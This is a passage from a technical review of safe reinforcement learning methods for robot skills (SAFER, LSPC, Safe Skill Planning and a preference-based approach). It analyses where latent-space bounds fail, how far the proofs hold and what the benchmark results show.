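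An invented example shows how. The gripper has to pass a thin glass divider, and a is its sideways position in centimetres. Half of the recorded positions cluster around −1 and half around +1, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.2. Any position between −0.5 and 0.5 breaks the glass.

A one-dimensional flow that fits this distribution exactly must preserve or reverse order, so it maps the middle of the bell curve, z = 0, to the middle of the recorded positions, a = 0, which is the centre of the pane. Every bound contains z = 0, so no η excludes the unsafe actions.

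| Position a | Safe? | Density p(a) | Distance of z from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0.000007 | 0 |
| 0.5 | on the border | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| 1 | yes | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | yes | 0.044 | 2.74 |

Passing at a = 1 is about 134,000 times as likely as hitting the centre of the pane, yet its latent value z is further from zero. The flow stretches a tiny part of the latent space, where |z| is below about 0.008, across the whole unsafe band. If the gripper can't move further than 1.5 cm to either side, every safe position is at least as likely as every unsafe one. The example therefore satisfies the ranking in the assumption, though not by much near the border.

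Tightening the bound on z makes breaking the pane more likely. A z drawn from the bell curve breaks it about 0.6% of the time, but the rate rises to 0.9% among draws with |z| below 1, 8% below 0.1, and 100% below 0.008. The contrastive loss doesn't solve the problem either. If it made the unsafe band ten times less likely, the dangerous part of the latent space would be ten times narrower but would still be centred on zero.

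The example is extreme because the two clusters are equally large. If 90% of the recorded positions were on the left, the pane would correspond to values of z between about 1.25 and 1.29. A bound of 1.2 would then exclude the pane, but it would also exclude the whole right-hand route, which is safe.

### What remains true

A weaker version of the proposition holds for a single state and a single c. Because the decoder is continuous, a small enough η works if z = 0 decodes to an action well inside the safe region. No η works if z = 0 decodes to an unsafe action. Whether a bound exists therefore depends on one action per state, which is easy to test by decoding z = 0 in many states and checking the results. For one η to work in every state, these actions also need a safety margin that doesn't shrink towards zero across states.

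If the ranking assumption holds, limiting the density is better than limiting z, because each state then has a cutoff above which every action is safe. Checking the density before acting would take little compute with a flow. In the glass example, a cutoff of 0.044 rules out the pane and leaves both routes open. However, each state might need its own cutoff, and the cutoff is only as reliable as the ranking. Slack and colleagues do not try limiting the density.

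### Random tests and policies that optimise

The calibration test samples z at random, but a trained high-level policy chooses z to earn reward. In the glass example, random sampling breaks the pane 0.6% of the time, well under a 15% limit. If the reward depends on speed and the quickest route is straight through the glass, a policy that always outputs z = 0 breaks the pane every time, with the same decoder and bound. The test measures how common unsafe choices are within the bound, but it gives little information about how often a policy will make them when they increase its reward.

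A policy might still rarely hit such a narrow target. If its choices of z vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, it hits the pane about 6% of the time, but with a standard deviation of 0.01, it hits the pane more than half the time. Soft actor-critic, which Slack and colleagues use, adds an entropy bonus that rewards randomness and so discourages very precise choices. But this protection is accidental, and it disappears if the agent switches to the policy's average output after training, as practitioners often do.

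There is some evidence that a policy can settle on misleading points even within a bounded latent space. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) studies offline reinforcement learning with a decoder trained on recordings. In a small two-dimensional task, the agent had to get around a wall to reach a target. Although z stayed within the permitted range, without an entropy bonus the policy became nearly deterministic and settled on a false peak in its estimate of future reward, leaving the agent stuck at the wall. With the bonus, the agent reached the target. The paper deals with errors in the reward estimate, not safety labels, but optimisation would presumably also lead a policy to unsafe behaviour that earned real reward.

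*Let Offline RL Flow* (2022) describes a related risk that a policy maximising estimated value will exploit parts of the latent space that decode to actions unlike those in the recordings. Its solution is to train the flow from a uniform distribution with fixed limits, so no outlying regions need to be cut off afterwards. This should help with unusual actions at the edges of the latent space, but not with the glass pane, which lies in the middle.

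In SAFER's experiments, optimisation didn't push violations up to the 15% limit. The highest violation rate during training was about 3.4%, on Task 5. These tasks may be unusually favourable, however. Touching the container rarely helps the robot extract the object, so the reward does little to encourage violations. A harder test would be a task in which the unsafe action is a shortcut.

### Why a continuous decoder has to cross the gap

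The problem in the glass example can also occur in more than one dimension and with decoders other than flows. The permitted latent region is connected, so a path inside it joins any two values of z. A continuous decoder turns that path into a continuous path of actions. In one dimension, if the region contains one z for passing on the left and another for passing on the right, some z between them must decode to an action in the gap. With more dimensions, the path might avoid the danger, for example by lifting the gripper over the pane. If no continuous path of safe actions joins the two safe regions, the permitted latent region must either leave one of them out or include latents that decode to unsafe actions.

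This is a known topological limit in generative modelling. The survey *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) explains that if the starting distribution has fewer separate clusters than the target, a flow has to put some probability in the empty space between the target's clusters. In *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019), Cornish, Caterini and colleagues prove that if the two distributions occupy regions with different shapes, such as one piece against two, a flow can approximate the target arbitrarily well only if its bi-Lipschitz constant grows without limit. This constant is the largest factor by which the flow or its inverse can stretch distances.

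In their two-dimensional experiments, a 10-layer flow visibly leaked probability outside the data, and a 100-layer flow leaked less. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) shows the same effect in an eight-layer real NVP flow, which covered all the clusters in the data but also put a thin strip of probability between them. SAFER's final version has three layers, fewer than any of these flows.

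Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, extend the argument to other models that transform a bell curve with a neural network, including variational autoencoders. They use the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a decoder can magnify a change in z. For two equally large clusters with standard deviation σ and a distance D between their centres, an exact decoder needs a Lipschitz constant of at least

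σ·exp(D²/(8σ²))

In the glass example, D = 2 and σ = 0.2, so the constant has to be about 54,000. The exact flow reaches this slope at z = 0.

Real decoders are usually much smoother, partly because developers often limit the Lipschitz constant to stabilise training. A decoder with a constant of 10 needs a latent distance of at least 0.1 to cross the one-centimetre band. By Salmona and colleagues' theorem, at least 4% of random samples then break the glass, if the rest are split evenly between the two sides. A smooth decoder therefore produces unsafe actions often enough for a random test to detect them. A steep decoder fits the recordings better and does well in a random test, but a tiny change in z can move the gripper from one side of the pane to the other. Random tests therefore reveal less about what a policy could do as the decoder's fit to the two clusters improves.

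Steepness can also cause numerical errors. Cornish and colleagues cite earlier findings that many common flows become impossible to invert accurately during training. SAFER sets η by running its flow backwards, so errors in the inverse would affect the bound.

A similar limit applies across states. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when obstacles leave a hole in the space of safe states, a safe policy sometimes has to change its action abruptly as the state changes. In those cases, any continuous policy violates the constraint from some starting states. For example, a car heading for an obstacle in the middle of the road has to commit to one side, but a policy that changes smoothly from steering left to steering right has to go straight in some states in between. Combining a continuous high-level policy with a continuous decoder doesn't avoid this, since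 the combination is also continuous.

### Remedies for the gap

Most proposed remedies aim to generate better samples. For safety, they must meet the stricter requirement of stopping a policy from choosing a z in the gap.

*Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* replaces the usual bell curve with a resampled starting distribution, and *Normalizing flow sampling with Langevin dynamics in the latent space* (2023) changes how the sampler moves through the latent space. Both can make samples from the gap rarer. But the high-level policy picks z itself, so neither method protects the agent unless the same filter also applies to the policy's choices.

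Splitting the decoder into several maps is more promising. *Discretely Indexed Flows* (2022) adds a discrete index to the flow. If the high-level policy chose the index as well as z, one index could cover the left-hand route and another the right-hand route, each with its own bound. The latent space would no longer be connected. The policy would have to learn both discrete and continuous choices, and training would have to assign the routes to different indices.

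Cornish and colleagues use a continuous index instead. They show that the resulting model can reproduce separate regions exactly, but its likelihood can no longer be computed exactly, only bounded from below. This is awkward for SAFER's contrastive loss, because lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that the likelihood falls.

Another option is to reject any z where the decoder is very steep. According to Salmona and colleagues, Tanielian and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for generative adversarial networks, based on the idea that the steep parts fall between clusters. In the glass example, rejecting every z where the slope exceeds about 9 would remove the pane and nothing else. However, a steep region only indicates a gap in the recordings, so this filter wouldn't catch a dangerous action that the recordings contain many times.

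Diffusion models turn noise into data in many small steps. In Salmona and colleagues' experiments, they reproduced separate clusters well while the underlying network stayed fairly smooth. But the whole chain of steps is a continuous function of the noise, so a policy that controls the noise can still reach the gap between clusters.

### What a sound guarantee would need

A guarantee has to cover the worst z that the policy might choose. The most direct way to get one is to check, before the agent acts, that the decoded action is in a set verified as safe in that state. The agent also needs a safe action to fall back on when the check fails. SAFER assumes that a safe action always exists, but that isn't enough, because the agent has to know which action it is.

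Checking whether an action is safe is straightforward when the constraint is a known formula. *FlowPG* (2024) trains a flow on valid actions so that the policy's latent choices decode to valid actions, assuming the flow is well trained. Checking the decoded actions against the formula would make that assumption unnecessary. SAFER is meant for constraints that nobody can write down, so its checker would also have to be learned and would make its own mistakes. Carefully selecting the training recordings would not replace a checker, since nearly all the recordings in the glass example are safe.

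Statistical testing can support a narrower claim. If a finished policy completes n independent episodes without a violation, we can be 95% confident that its violation rate per episode is below roughly 3/n. Supporting a limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 clean episodes. The result applies only to that policy and that distribution of tasks. Further training changes the policy and invalidates the result, so this kind of test can't cover the learning phase.

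Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show what a guarantee from recorded data can look like. They compute a shield, which is a list of permitted actions for each state:

1. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and put a confidence interval around every transition probability. If an action occurs N times in a state, the interval extends √(log(2/δ′)/(2N)) to either side of the estimate, where δ′ is the permitted chance of error for that transition.
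2. For each action, calculate the worst-case probability, over all transition probabilities within the intervals, of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one. The calculation assumes that the agent then acts as safely as possible.
3. Permit the action only if this probability exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted action also meets the threshold in the real environment. They set δ, the total chance of error over all transitions, to 0.1. The proof assumes that the designers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and that every state has an action that meets the threshold. When a state has no such action, the practical version allows the actions that come closest, and the guarantee does not apply there.

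Even this guarantee is limited, because the threshold applies to each decision separately and ignores risks already taken. Suppose θ = 0.2 and the agent can either follow a perfectly safe route to the target or take an action that has a 19% chance of disaster and otherwise leaves it in the same state. The shield permits the risky action, because an agent that takes it once and then follows the safe route still succeeds 81% of the time. But if the agent keeps choosing that action, the chance of disaster within five attempts is 65%.

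In experiments on four benchmarks, the shield improved both average and worst-case results, mostly when data were scarce. On the largest benchmark, a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of runs with a shield beat the overall average without one. The other three benchmarks have between 26 and 64 states, and all four have only four or five actions.

Scaling this to SAFER's setting would be difficult. A grid with 64 states, four actions and three possible outcomes per action has 768 transitions. If δ = 0.1 is divided evenly among them, estimating each probability to within 0.05 takes about 1,900 recordings of every action in every state. A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice. It would first need to group images into a manageable number of states, and the guarantee would depend on that grouping being right.

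## Can risky behaviour be weighted down or screened out instead?

SAFER's training loss lowers the density of unsafe actions and can keep lowering it without limit. Two later methods avoid this problem. Latent Safety-Prioritized Constraints (LSPC), which Koirala and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, trains the decoder mainly on recorded actions with a low expected cost. Safe Skill Planning (SSkP), which Zhang and Guo published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026, trains its decoder without safety labels and uses a risk predictor to screen skills before the agent carries them out.

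### Weighting actions by expected cost

LSPC learns from recordings with a reward and a cost for every step. It trains critics, networks that estimate future reward or cost. The cost critic Q^c(s, a) estimates the total discounted cost after action a in state s, and V^c(s) is a reference value for the state. An action that causes no violation itself but leads to one later gets a high Q^c. SAFER's step labels mark only the step where the violation happens, so LSPC has more information about actions that start an accident.

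A conditional variational autoencoder then learns to rebuild the recorded actions from a latent vector z with 32 components. Its training loss for each action has a weight:

w(s, a) = exp(λ·(V^c(s) − Q^c(s, a)))

An action with a lower cost than the reference gets a weight above 1, and one with a higher cost gets a weight below 1. This technique is called advantage-weighted regression. Koirala and colleagues set λ to 2 and cap the weights at 200.

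Suppose that nine out of ten recorded actions in some state have an expected cost of 1, and the tenth has an expected cost of 0. With λ = 2, the safe action weighs e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as each of the others, but the costly actions still make up 55% of the total weight. With λ = 4, their share falls to 14%. All the weights are positive, so the loss can't diverge as SAFER's can, but it also never directly lowers a dangerous action's density. If most of the recorded actions are unsafe, the decoder may also produce mostly unsafe actions. In the driving tasks, Koirala and colleagues also give zero weight to actions whose estimated cost exceeds 0.02.

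They argue that, with enough training, the method should find the best policy even if the dataset contains a single safe example. This seems wrong for a fixed λ. Once the critics have settled, more training fits the weighted data more closely but doesn't change the weights much. If one action in 10,000 is safe and gets the maximum weight of 200, while the others each get 1, the safe action has about 2% of the total weight.

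The weights also depend on the critics being accurate. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that the variance of the policy update grows exponentially with the critic's error. With λ = 2, underestimating an action's cost by 1 makes its weight 7.4 times too large. Capping the weights limits the damage, but all actions that reach the cap then get the same weight in training.

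The loss for V^c also makes the cost estimates optimistic. The formula penalises a V^c that is too high more than one that is too low, although Koirala and colleagues say that it discourages underestimates of cost. V^c therefore settles towards the costs of the safer recorded actions. Since Q^c is built from the V^c of the next state, it estimates what an action will cost if the agent behaves fairly safely afterwards, which an agent seeking reward may not do.

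### Seeking reward inside the safe space

The decoder supports two policies. LSPC-S, the conservative one, samples z at random from a small region around zero and decodes it. LSPC-O adds a second encoder, μ(z | s), which reads only the state and outputs a z that should lead to a high reward. It plays the part of the high-level policy and minimises

−E[exp(ζ·(Q^r(s, a) − V^r(s)))·log p(a | s, z)], with z drawn from μ(z | s)

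Q^r and V^r are the reward versions of the critics, and ζ is also 2. The exponential gives more weight to recorded actions that earn more than is typical for their state, and the encoder learns to produce values of z that make the decoder reproduce those actions. The gradient passes through the decoder without updating it. The decoder continues to learn from its own loss in the training loop, whereas SAFER's is fixed beforehand.

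A tanh function keeps each component of z between −ε and ε. This should make dangerous, high-reward actions hard to reach, because the decoder has had little training on them. Koirala and colleagues use ε = 0.25 in most tasks and 0.6 in most of the Bullet Safety Gym tasks.

This box has the bell curve's highest density but, in 32 dimensions, almost none of its probability, so it is not the high-probability region they describe. One component falls within ±0.25 about 20% of the time, and all 32 do so about 3 times in 10²³. If the latent vectors used in training roughly follow the bell curve, as the KL term encourages, the decoder practically never trains on a z inside the box. It has to interpolate there, presumably towards an average of the recorded behaviour. An average is harmless when the safe actions are close together, but in the earlier glass example it would lead into the pane. The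 problem is smaller if the decoder ignores most of the 32 components, as often happens in variational autoencoders.

Koirala and colleagues also reversed the roles, training the decoder to earn reward and the encoder to reduce cost. In a simulated running task with a speed limit, the encoder could not find low-cost behaviour when ε was small. A larger ε reduced the cost but also the reward. Safety information seems to work better in the decoder than in a policy added on top of it, at least in this environment.

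### What the bounds assume

Koirala and colleagues prove limits on how far LSPC-O can fall short of the best policy that satisfies the constraint, and on how far it can exceed the cost limit κ. The proofs assume that LSPC-O's policy π is close to the safe policy π_s, with KL(π ‖ π_s) ≤ ε₁, and that π_s is close to the optimal policy π*, with KL(π_s ‖ π*) ≤ ε₂. The expected cost then satisfies

V_c(π) − κ ≤ (2C/(1 − γ)²)·(√(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2))

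C is the largest cost that a single step can incur. The bound on lost reward has the same form, with the largest reward in place of C.

These bounds are loose at the discount factor Koirala and colleagues use, γ = 0.99. If C = 1 and both divergences are 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 2,800, though no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. Both divergences would have to be below about 0.0000125 for the bound to rule out any possible cost. The second assumption is also hard to meet, because it requires the conservative policy to be nearly optimal already.

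A second set of results says that the excess cost shrinks with the number of samples N, at a rate of 1/N^(0.25+v) for any positive v. From this they conclude that an error of χ needs roughly 1/χ⁴ samples. For χ = 0.1 that would be about 10,000, ignoring constants. The proof has three problems:

- It replaces an average over the states that the optimal policy visits with an average over the recorded states. Suppose the optimal policy spends all its time in a state that makes up 1% of the recordings, and the learned policy is wrong only there. The learned policy is then wrong 100% of the time where it matters, but the recorded average shows an error of 1%.
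- It correctly says that a scaled error approaches a bell curve with some spread, but then treats the error as approaching zero. Without this step, the extra v disappears.
- It assumes that the learned policy already matches the optimal one on every recorded state. The algorithm can't check this, because it doesn't know the optimal policy.

The 1/χ⁴ figure might hold under extra assumptions, including a limit on how much more often the optimal policy visits a state than the recordings do. As it stands, the proof doesn't show that violations disappear with enough data.

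### Benchmark results

The tests used 28 tasks from Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), a standard benchmark. Nine are driving tasks in the MetaDrive simulator, eleven come from Safety Gymnasium and eight from Bullet Safety Gym. Koirala and colleagues compared LSPC with four main baselines:

- BC-Safe imitates only the trajectories that stay within the cost limit.
- CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, is a sequence model that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs.
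- CPQ raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.
- FISOR trains a diffusion policy under hard safety constraints.

The table gives the average normalised reward, followed by the average normalised cost. The benchmark counts a cost below 1 as safe.

| Method | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | Safety Gymnasium (11 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
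| CDT | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 1.04 |
| CPQ | −0.06 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 3.48 | 0.33 / 1.12 |
| FISOR | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.03 |
| LSPC-S | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.04 |
| LSPC-O | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.54 / 0.20 |

LSPC-O kept its cost below 1 on all 28 tasks. FISOR did too, usually with a lower cost, but LSPC-O had a higher reward on 22 of them. The difference was largest in driving, where LSPC-O's reward was twice FISOR's. On some navigation tasks LSPC-O was safe but achieved little, with a reward of −0.12 on CarButton2 and 0.05 on CarPush2.

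"Safe" here means within a cost budget, so a safe policy can still commit violations. The normalised cost is an average over three limits, which for MetaDrive and Bullet Safety Gym are 10, 20 and 40 per episode. If the same policy is used for all three limits, a score of 1 corresponds to a raw cost of about 17 per episode. LSPC-O's score of 0.60 on the DroneCircle task then corresponds to a raw cost of about 10, which is roughly the strictest limit.

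The baseline figures come from the benchmark's developers and FISOR's publication, not from new runs. Koirala and colleagues raised ε to 0.6 in Bullet Safety Gym to compete better with the baselines. Choosing ε this way requires trial runs in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. They name the choice of ε as a key limitation.

Koirala and colleagues' ablations support the worry that random sampling understates the risk from an optimising policy. With λ at 1, 2 or 4, LSPC-S stayed safe on both tasks tested, and smaller values often earned more reward. But when LSPC-O used a decoder trained with a small λ, its costs rose, potentially to unsafe levels. Replacing the asymmetric critic loss with a symmetric one had a similar effect. They suggest that the encoder exploits errors in the decoder to earn more reward.

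Later researchers have treated LSPC as a serious baseline. *LexiSafe* (2026) calls LSPC-O competitive but claims a comparable balance of reward and safety with a simpler design. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) object to the computing time that generative models add. LSPC took about 3.5 hours to train on one consumer graphics card, while plain imitation took 35 minutes. Brahmanage and Kumar's method has no decoder and rules out any action whose estimated future cost exceeds the remaining budget.

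Keswani and colleagues keep a conditional variational autoencoder but let the latent region vary with the state. They estimate how close each state is to an unavoidable violation, sample z from the full bell curve when the state seems far from danger, and narrow the curve for states that seem closer. This addresses a weakness of both LSPC and SAFER, which use one fixed bound for every state.

### Did LSPC face a new task?

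In the benchmark, LSPC learned each task from recordings of that task, including its rewards. The only test outside this setting was in driving, where Koirala and colleagues took agents trained on the easiest and hardest configurations and ran them on the others for 20 episodes each, without further training. The road layouts changed from a straight-curve-straight sequence to intersections and roundabouts, and the traffic became denser or lighter.

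Both agents stayed within all three cost limits everywhere. The agent from the hardest setting earned more on easier roads than on its own. The agent from the easiest setting earned less elsewhere, particularly on the medium roads. This is encouraging evidence that the safe behaviour carries over to new surroundings, but the goal was the same, to drive along the road.

LSPC's design would suit a new task because a developer could freeze the decoder and replace the reward-seeking encoder with one trained on the new reward. Koirala and colleagues don't try this, and there is reason to expect problems. The original encoder learns only from recorded actions, whereas one that learns by trial and error would try a much wider range of decoder inputs and could trigger more of the decoder's errors.

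### Skills with unknown risk

SSkP uses SPiRL's skill model with ten-step skills and trains it on all the recordings, safe and unsafe. A separate network predicts risk as P(c = 1 | s, z), where c = 1 means a violation.

To train the predictor, Zhang and Guo mark a recorded state as positive, meaning dangerous, if a violation followed within ten steps. They treat all other states as unlabelled rather than safe, because some may be dangerous too. A walking robot may already be falling but hit the ground on the twelfth step, or the recording may stop before it does. Labelling such a state safe would train the predictor to miss danger. Violations are also rare in recordings from a competent agent, so there are few positive examples to correct the error.

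Positive-unlabelled learning is a way to train a classifier without confirmed negative examples. The idea is that the unlabelled set is a mixture, in which a share λ is really dangerous and the rest is safe. (This λ has nothing to do with LSPC's.) If the hidden dangerous examples resemble the labelled ones, subtracting λ times the loss on the labelled ones leaves the loss on the truly safe examples:

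loss = λ·L₁(positive) + max(0, L₀(unlabelled) − λ·L₀(positive))

L₁ is the average of −log P, which is small when the predictor classifies an example as dangerous, and L₀ is the average of −log(1 − P), which is small when it classifies an example as safe. The general formula allows a tolerance ξ below zero, but Zhang and Guo set it to 0.

Suppose there are ten unlabelled pairs of states and skills, two of which are dangerous, so λ = 0.2. The predictor gives a risk of 0.8 to every dangerous pair, labelled or not, and 0.1 to every safe one.

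1. The loss for calling the labelled pairs dangerous is L₁ = −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22.
2. The loss for calling the unlabelled pairs safe is L₀ = (8 × 0.105 + 2 × 1.609)/10 ≈ 0.406. Most of it comes from the two hidden dangerous pairs.
3. The loss for calling the labelled pairs safe is L₀ = −log 0.2 ≈ 1.609, and λ times this is 0.322.
4. The difference is 0.406 − 0.322 = 0.084, which is exactly what the eight safe pairs contribute.
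5. The total is 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.084 ≈ 0.13.

The subtraction lets the predicted risk for dangerous pairs rise towards 1. Without it, the two hidden pairs would lower the estimate as strongly as the labelled pairs raise it, and the predictor would settle on 0.5.

The floor at zero prevents a form of overfitting. A predictor that memorised the labelled pairs, giving them a risk of 0.99 and everything else 0.01, would have a difference of 0.01 − 0.92 = −0.91. A real loss on safe examples can't be negative, so the formula replaces the difference with 0, and making it more negative doesn't lower the loss any further.

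The method depends on a good estimate of λ. If the true share is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.1, the risk for dangerous pairs settles at 0.5 again. Zhang and Guo cite methods for estimating the share but don't report the value they used.

A more serious problem is the choice of skills in the training pairs. Near the end of a trajectory, fewer than ten actions remain, too few for the encoder to process. Zhang and Guo therefore pair every recorded state with a skill drawn from the skill prior instead of the skill that the recorded agent carried out. The label still describes what happened after the recorded actions, so once the state is known, the drawn skill carries no information about the label. An ideal predictor trained on these pairs would give every skill in a state the same risk, so it could recognise that a robot is stumbling but not identify which skill would prevent a fall.

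### Searching for the safest skill

Before each skill, the agent runs a cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples candidates and narrows its sampling around the best ones:

1. Start with the bell curve over z that the high-level policy outputs for the current state.
2. Sample 512 skills from the curve and ask the predictor for the risk of each.
3. Keep the k = 64 skills with the lowest predicted risk.
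4. Replace the curve's mean and variance with those of the 64 skills.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been six rounds, then sample one skill from the final curve and carry it out.

The algorithm as written in the 2025 preprint starts its search from the skill prior instead of the policy. Starting from the policy matters because the search ignores reward, so the task influences the choice only through the starting point, and each round can move further from it.

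If the predicted risk falls steadily in one direction, the mean moves about 1.65 standard deviations in the first round. After six rounds, it is almost 2.9 of the original standard deviations from its starting point. The policy would choose a skill that extreme about once in 500 attempts. The search does not keep z close to the recorded skills, so it can settle on the skills for which the predictor has the least training data.

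The search also favours skills whose risk the predictor underestimates, so the chosen skill can be riskier than predicted even when the predictor is accurate on average. If all 512 candidates had a true risk of 10%, and the predictor made independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the lowest-scoring candidate would appear to have a risk of about 1%.

Zhang and Guo report that predicted risk fell with each round in all four of their environments, reaching low values within four rounds in two of them. This shows that the search minimises the predictor's output, but only the violation counts can show whether the chosen skills are safer.

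### Learning from violations on the job

While the agent learns the task, it keeps updating the predictor. If a skill ends in a violation, the episode stops and the state and skill join the positive set. Otherwise they join the unlabelled set. The algorithm also adds the states the agent passes through during the skill, each again paired with a skill drawn from the prior. For a full ten-step skill, one new pair in ten contains the skill the agent carried out.

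These pairs are the first data that link a particular skill to its consequences, so the online updates probably matter more than the pre-training for telling skills apart. They also make the search partly self-correcting, because if it keeps choosing a skill that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, the agent eventually has an accident and the estimated risk rises. Accidents are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot might not survive many of them.

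### Results for Safe Skill Planning

The experiments used four simulated robots, called Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid. A violation meant falling over for Ant and Hopper, and the head hitting the ground for Cheetah and Humanoid. The offline data were 100,000 steps from an agent trained for 10 million steps with SMBPO, a safe reinforcement learning method. Each method then trained for 1 million steps, with results averaged over five runs.

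The first of the three baselines, Recovery RL, learns a backup policy from the offline data and switches to it when a state looks dangerous. The second, CPQ, trains its policy on the offline data, then continues training online. The third, SMBPO, learns a model of the environment and penalises predicted trajectories that become unsafe.

Zhang and Guo plot reward against cumulative violations and report that SSkP earned higher rewards with fewer violations than Recovery RL in all four environments, and clearly beat SMBPO in three. CPQ had the fewest violations but never learned to perform well. In a second set of plots in their appendix, however, SSkP's violations were only comparable to those of the next-best method on Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid. On Cheetah, its reward over time was also comparable to that of Recovery RL and SMBPO.

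Their summary measure divides the average reward per step by the total number of violations. The table shows it multiplied by 1,000, with standard deviations:

| Robot | SSkP | Recovery RL | CPQ | SMBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 13.12 ± 13.20 | 11.80 ± 2.17 | 28.68 ± 16.74 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 ± 28.66 | 146.30 ± 21.98 | 92.25 ± 44.68 | 147.00 ± 37.63 |
| Hopper | 8.86 ± 1.93 | 7.10 ± 1.91 | 6.21 ± 0.71 | 5.74 ± 1.15 |
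| Humanoid | 0.72 ± 0.34 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |

SSkP leads in three environments, but its margin over the next-best method is within one standard deviation each time, and on Humanoid there is essentially no difference. The ratio can also favour overcautious agents, since one that earns 1 per step with 10 violations scores higher than one that earns 5 per step with 60. SMBPO has the best ratio on Ant, although Zhang and Guo say it failed to learn a good policy there.

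Zhang and Guo's 2025 preprint has the same means in this table but describes them as averages over three runs, not five. Adding two runs would almost certainly change the averages, so one of the descriptions may be wrong.

The ablations on Ant and Hopper give better support for screening. Performance fell when Zhang and Guo replaced the six-round search with a single round that picked the lowest-risk candidate, and it fell substantially further when they removed the predictor and kept only the learned skills.

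SSkP also needs a fair amount of data. With half the recordings, its score on Hopper fell from 8.86 to 7.96, and with a tenth it fell to 4.94, below all three baselines. On Ant, its score fell from 23.54 to 10.06 with a tenth of the recordings, also below every baseline. However, Zhang and Guo always gave the full set to the baselines that use offline data.

The violation counts exclude violations made while producing the recordings. The SMBPO agent that supplied the recordings had trained for ten times as long as any method in the comparison, and presumably fell many times. It also trained on the same four robots, so SSkP learned the same tasks its data came from, as LSPC did in its main benchmark. Neither experiment tests whether skills from one task stay safe on another.

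### What each method needs on a new task

| | SAFER | LSPC | SSkP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the recordings | violation and success | cost and reward | violation |
| Safety signal during the new task | none | none | every violation |
| Extra work before acting | infer the safety variable | none | 3,072 risk estimates per ten-step skill |
| Evaluation | tasks that also supplied data | the same task, plus new driving conditions | the same task |

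SSkP requires the most at deployment. If the new task gives no safety signal, the agent could still screen skills with the pre-trained predictor, but that predictor has learned almost nothing about how skills differ, and its errors would go uncorrected. An obvious improvement would be to pair each recorded state with the skill the encoder infers from the actual actions. Sequences cut short by a violation are the most informative, but they would need padding or an encoder that accepts variable lengths.

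LSPC needs no safety signal and little computation at deployment, but it cannot detect errors in its decoder. Keswani and colleagues combine the two approaches by training a decoder with safety information, then filtering its candidate actions with critics learned offline. With no violations to learn from, this filter is limited by the quality of the recordings, and the critics must evaluate actions that the decoder proposes rather than the ones they were trained on.

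## Can safe skills be learned from people's preferences instead of violation labels?

SAFER, LSPC and Safe Skill Planning all need recordings in which someone has marked the violations or given each step a cost. People may find it easier to watch two clips of behaviour and pick the better one. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Qian Lin and Daniel Brown of the University of Utah learn safe skills from these choices, without asking anyone about safety.

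### Different goals, shared limits

Lin and Brown assume that users want different things but avoid the same dangers. One user might want a robot to reach the north corner of a room and another the south corner, while both dislike seeing it drive through a hazard. Formally, a user with goal g has a hidden reward with two parts:

r(s, a, g) = r_user(s, a, g) + r_share(s, a)

The first part depends on the goal. The second is the same for everyone: −K if the action is unsafe in that state, and 0 otherwise. The sum of r over a trajectory is its utility u. Users choose between two trajectories with some randomness, following the Bradley–Terry model:

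P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(u(τ₁)) / (exp(u(τ₁)) + exp(u(τ₂)))

If two trajectories have equal utility, the user chooses each with 50% probability. If one leads by 2, the user chooses it with 88% probability. The learning algorithm receives the trajectories and the choices, grouped by user. It doesn't receive the user's goal or either part of the reward. On the downstream task, it receives a new reward, r_new, that measures progress but not safety.

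### Why not add a learned reward to the task reward?

The obvious approach is to fit a single reward r̂ to everyone's choices and train an agent on the weighted sum (1 − ω)·r_new + ω·r̂. Lin and Brown prove one encouraging and one discouraging result about r̂.

The encouraging result, their Theorem 4.2, says that r̂ ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one if there is unlimited data and

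K > 2L · max|r_user|

where L is the number of steps in a trajectory. Two trajectories can differ in task reward by at most 2L · max|r_user|, so with a larger K a single violation outweighs any difference in goals, and all users agree on every pair of one safe and one unsafe trajectory. The proof then uses a theorem by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, which says that a single reward fitted to a mixed crowd ranks trajectories by their Borda count. This is the share of comparisons that a trajectory would win against all the others, averaged over users in proportion to the data they supply. A trajectory that every user prefers to another always has the higher count.

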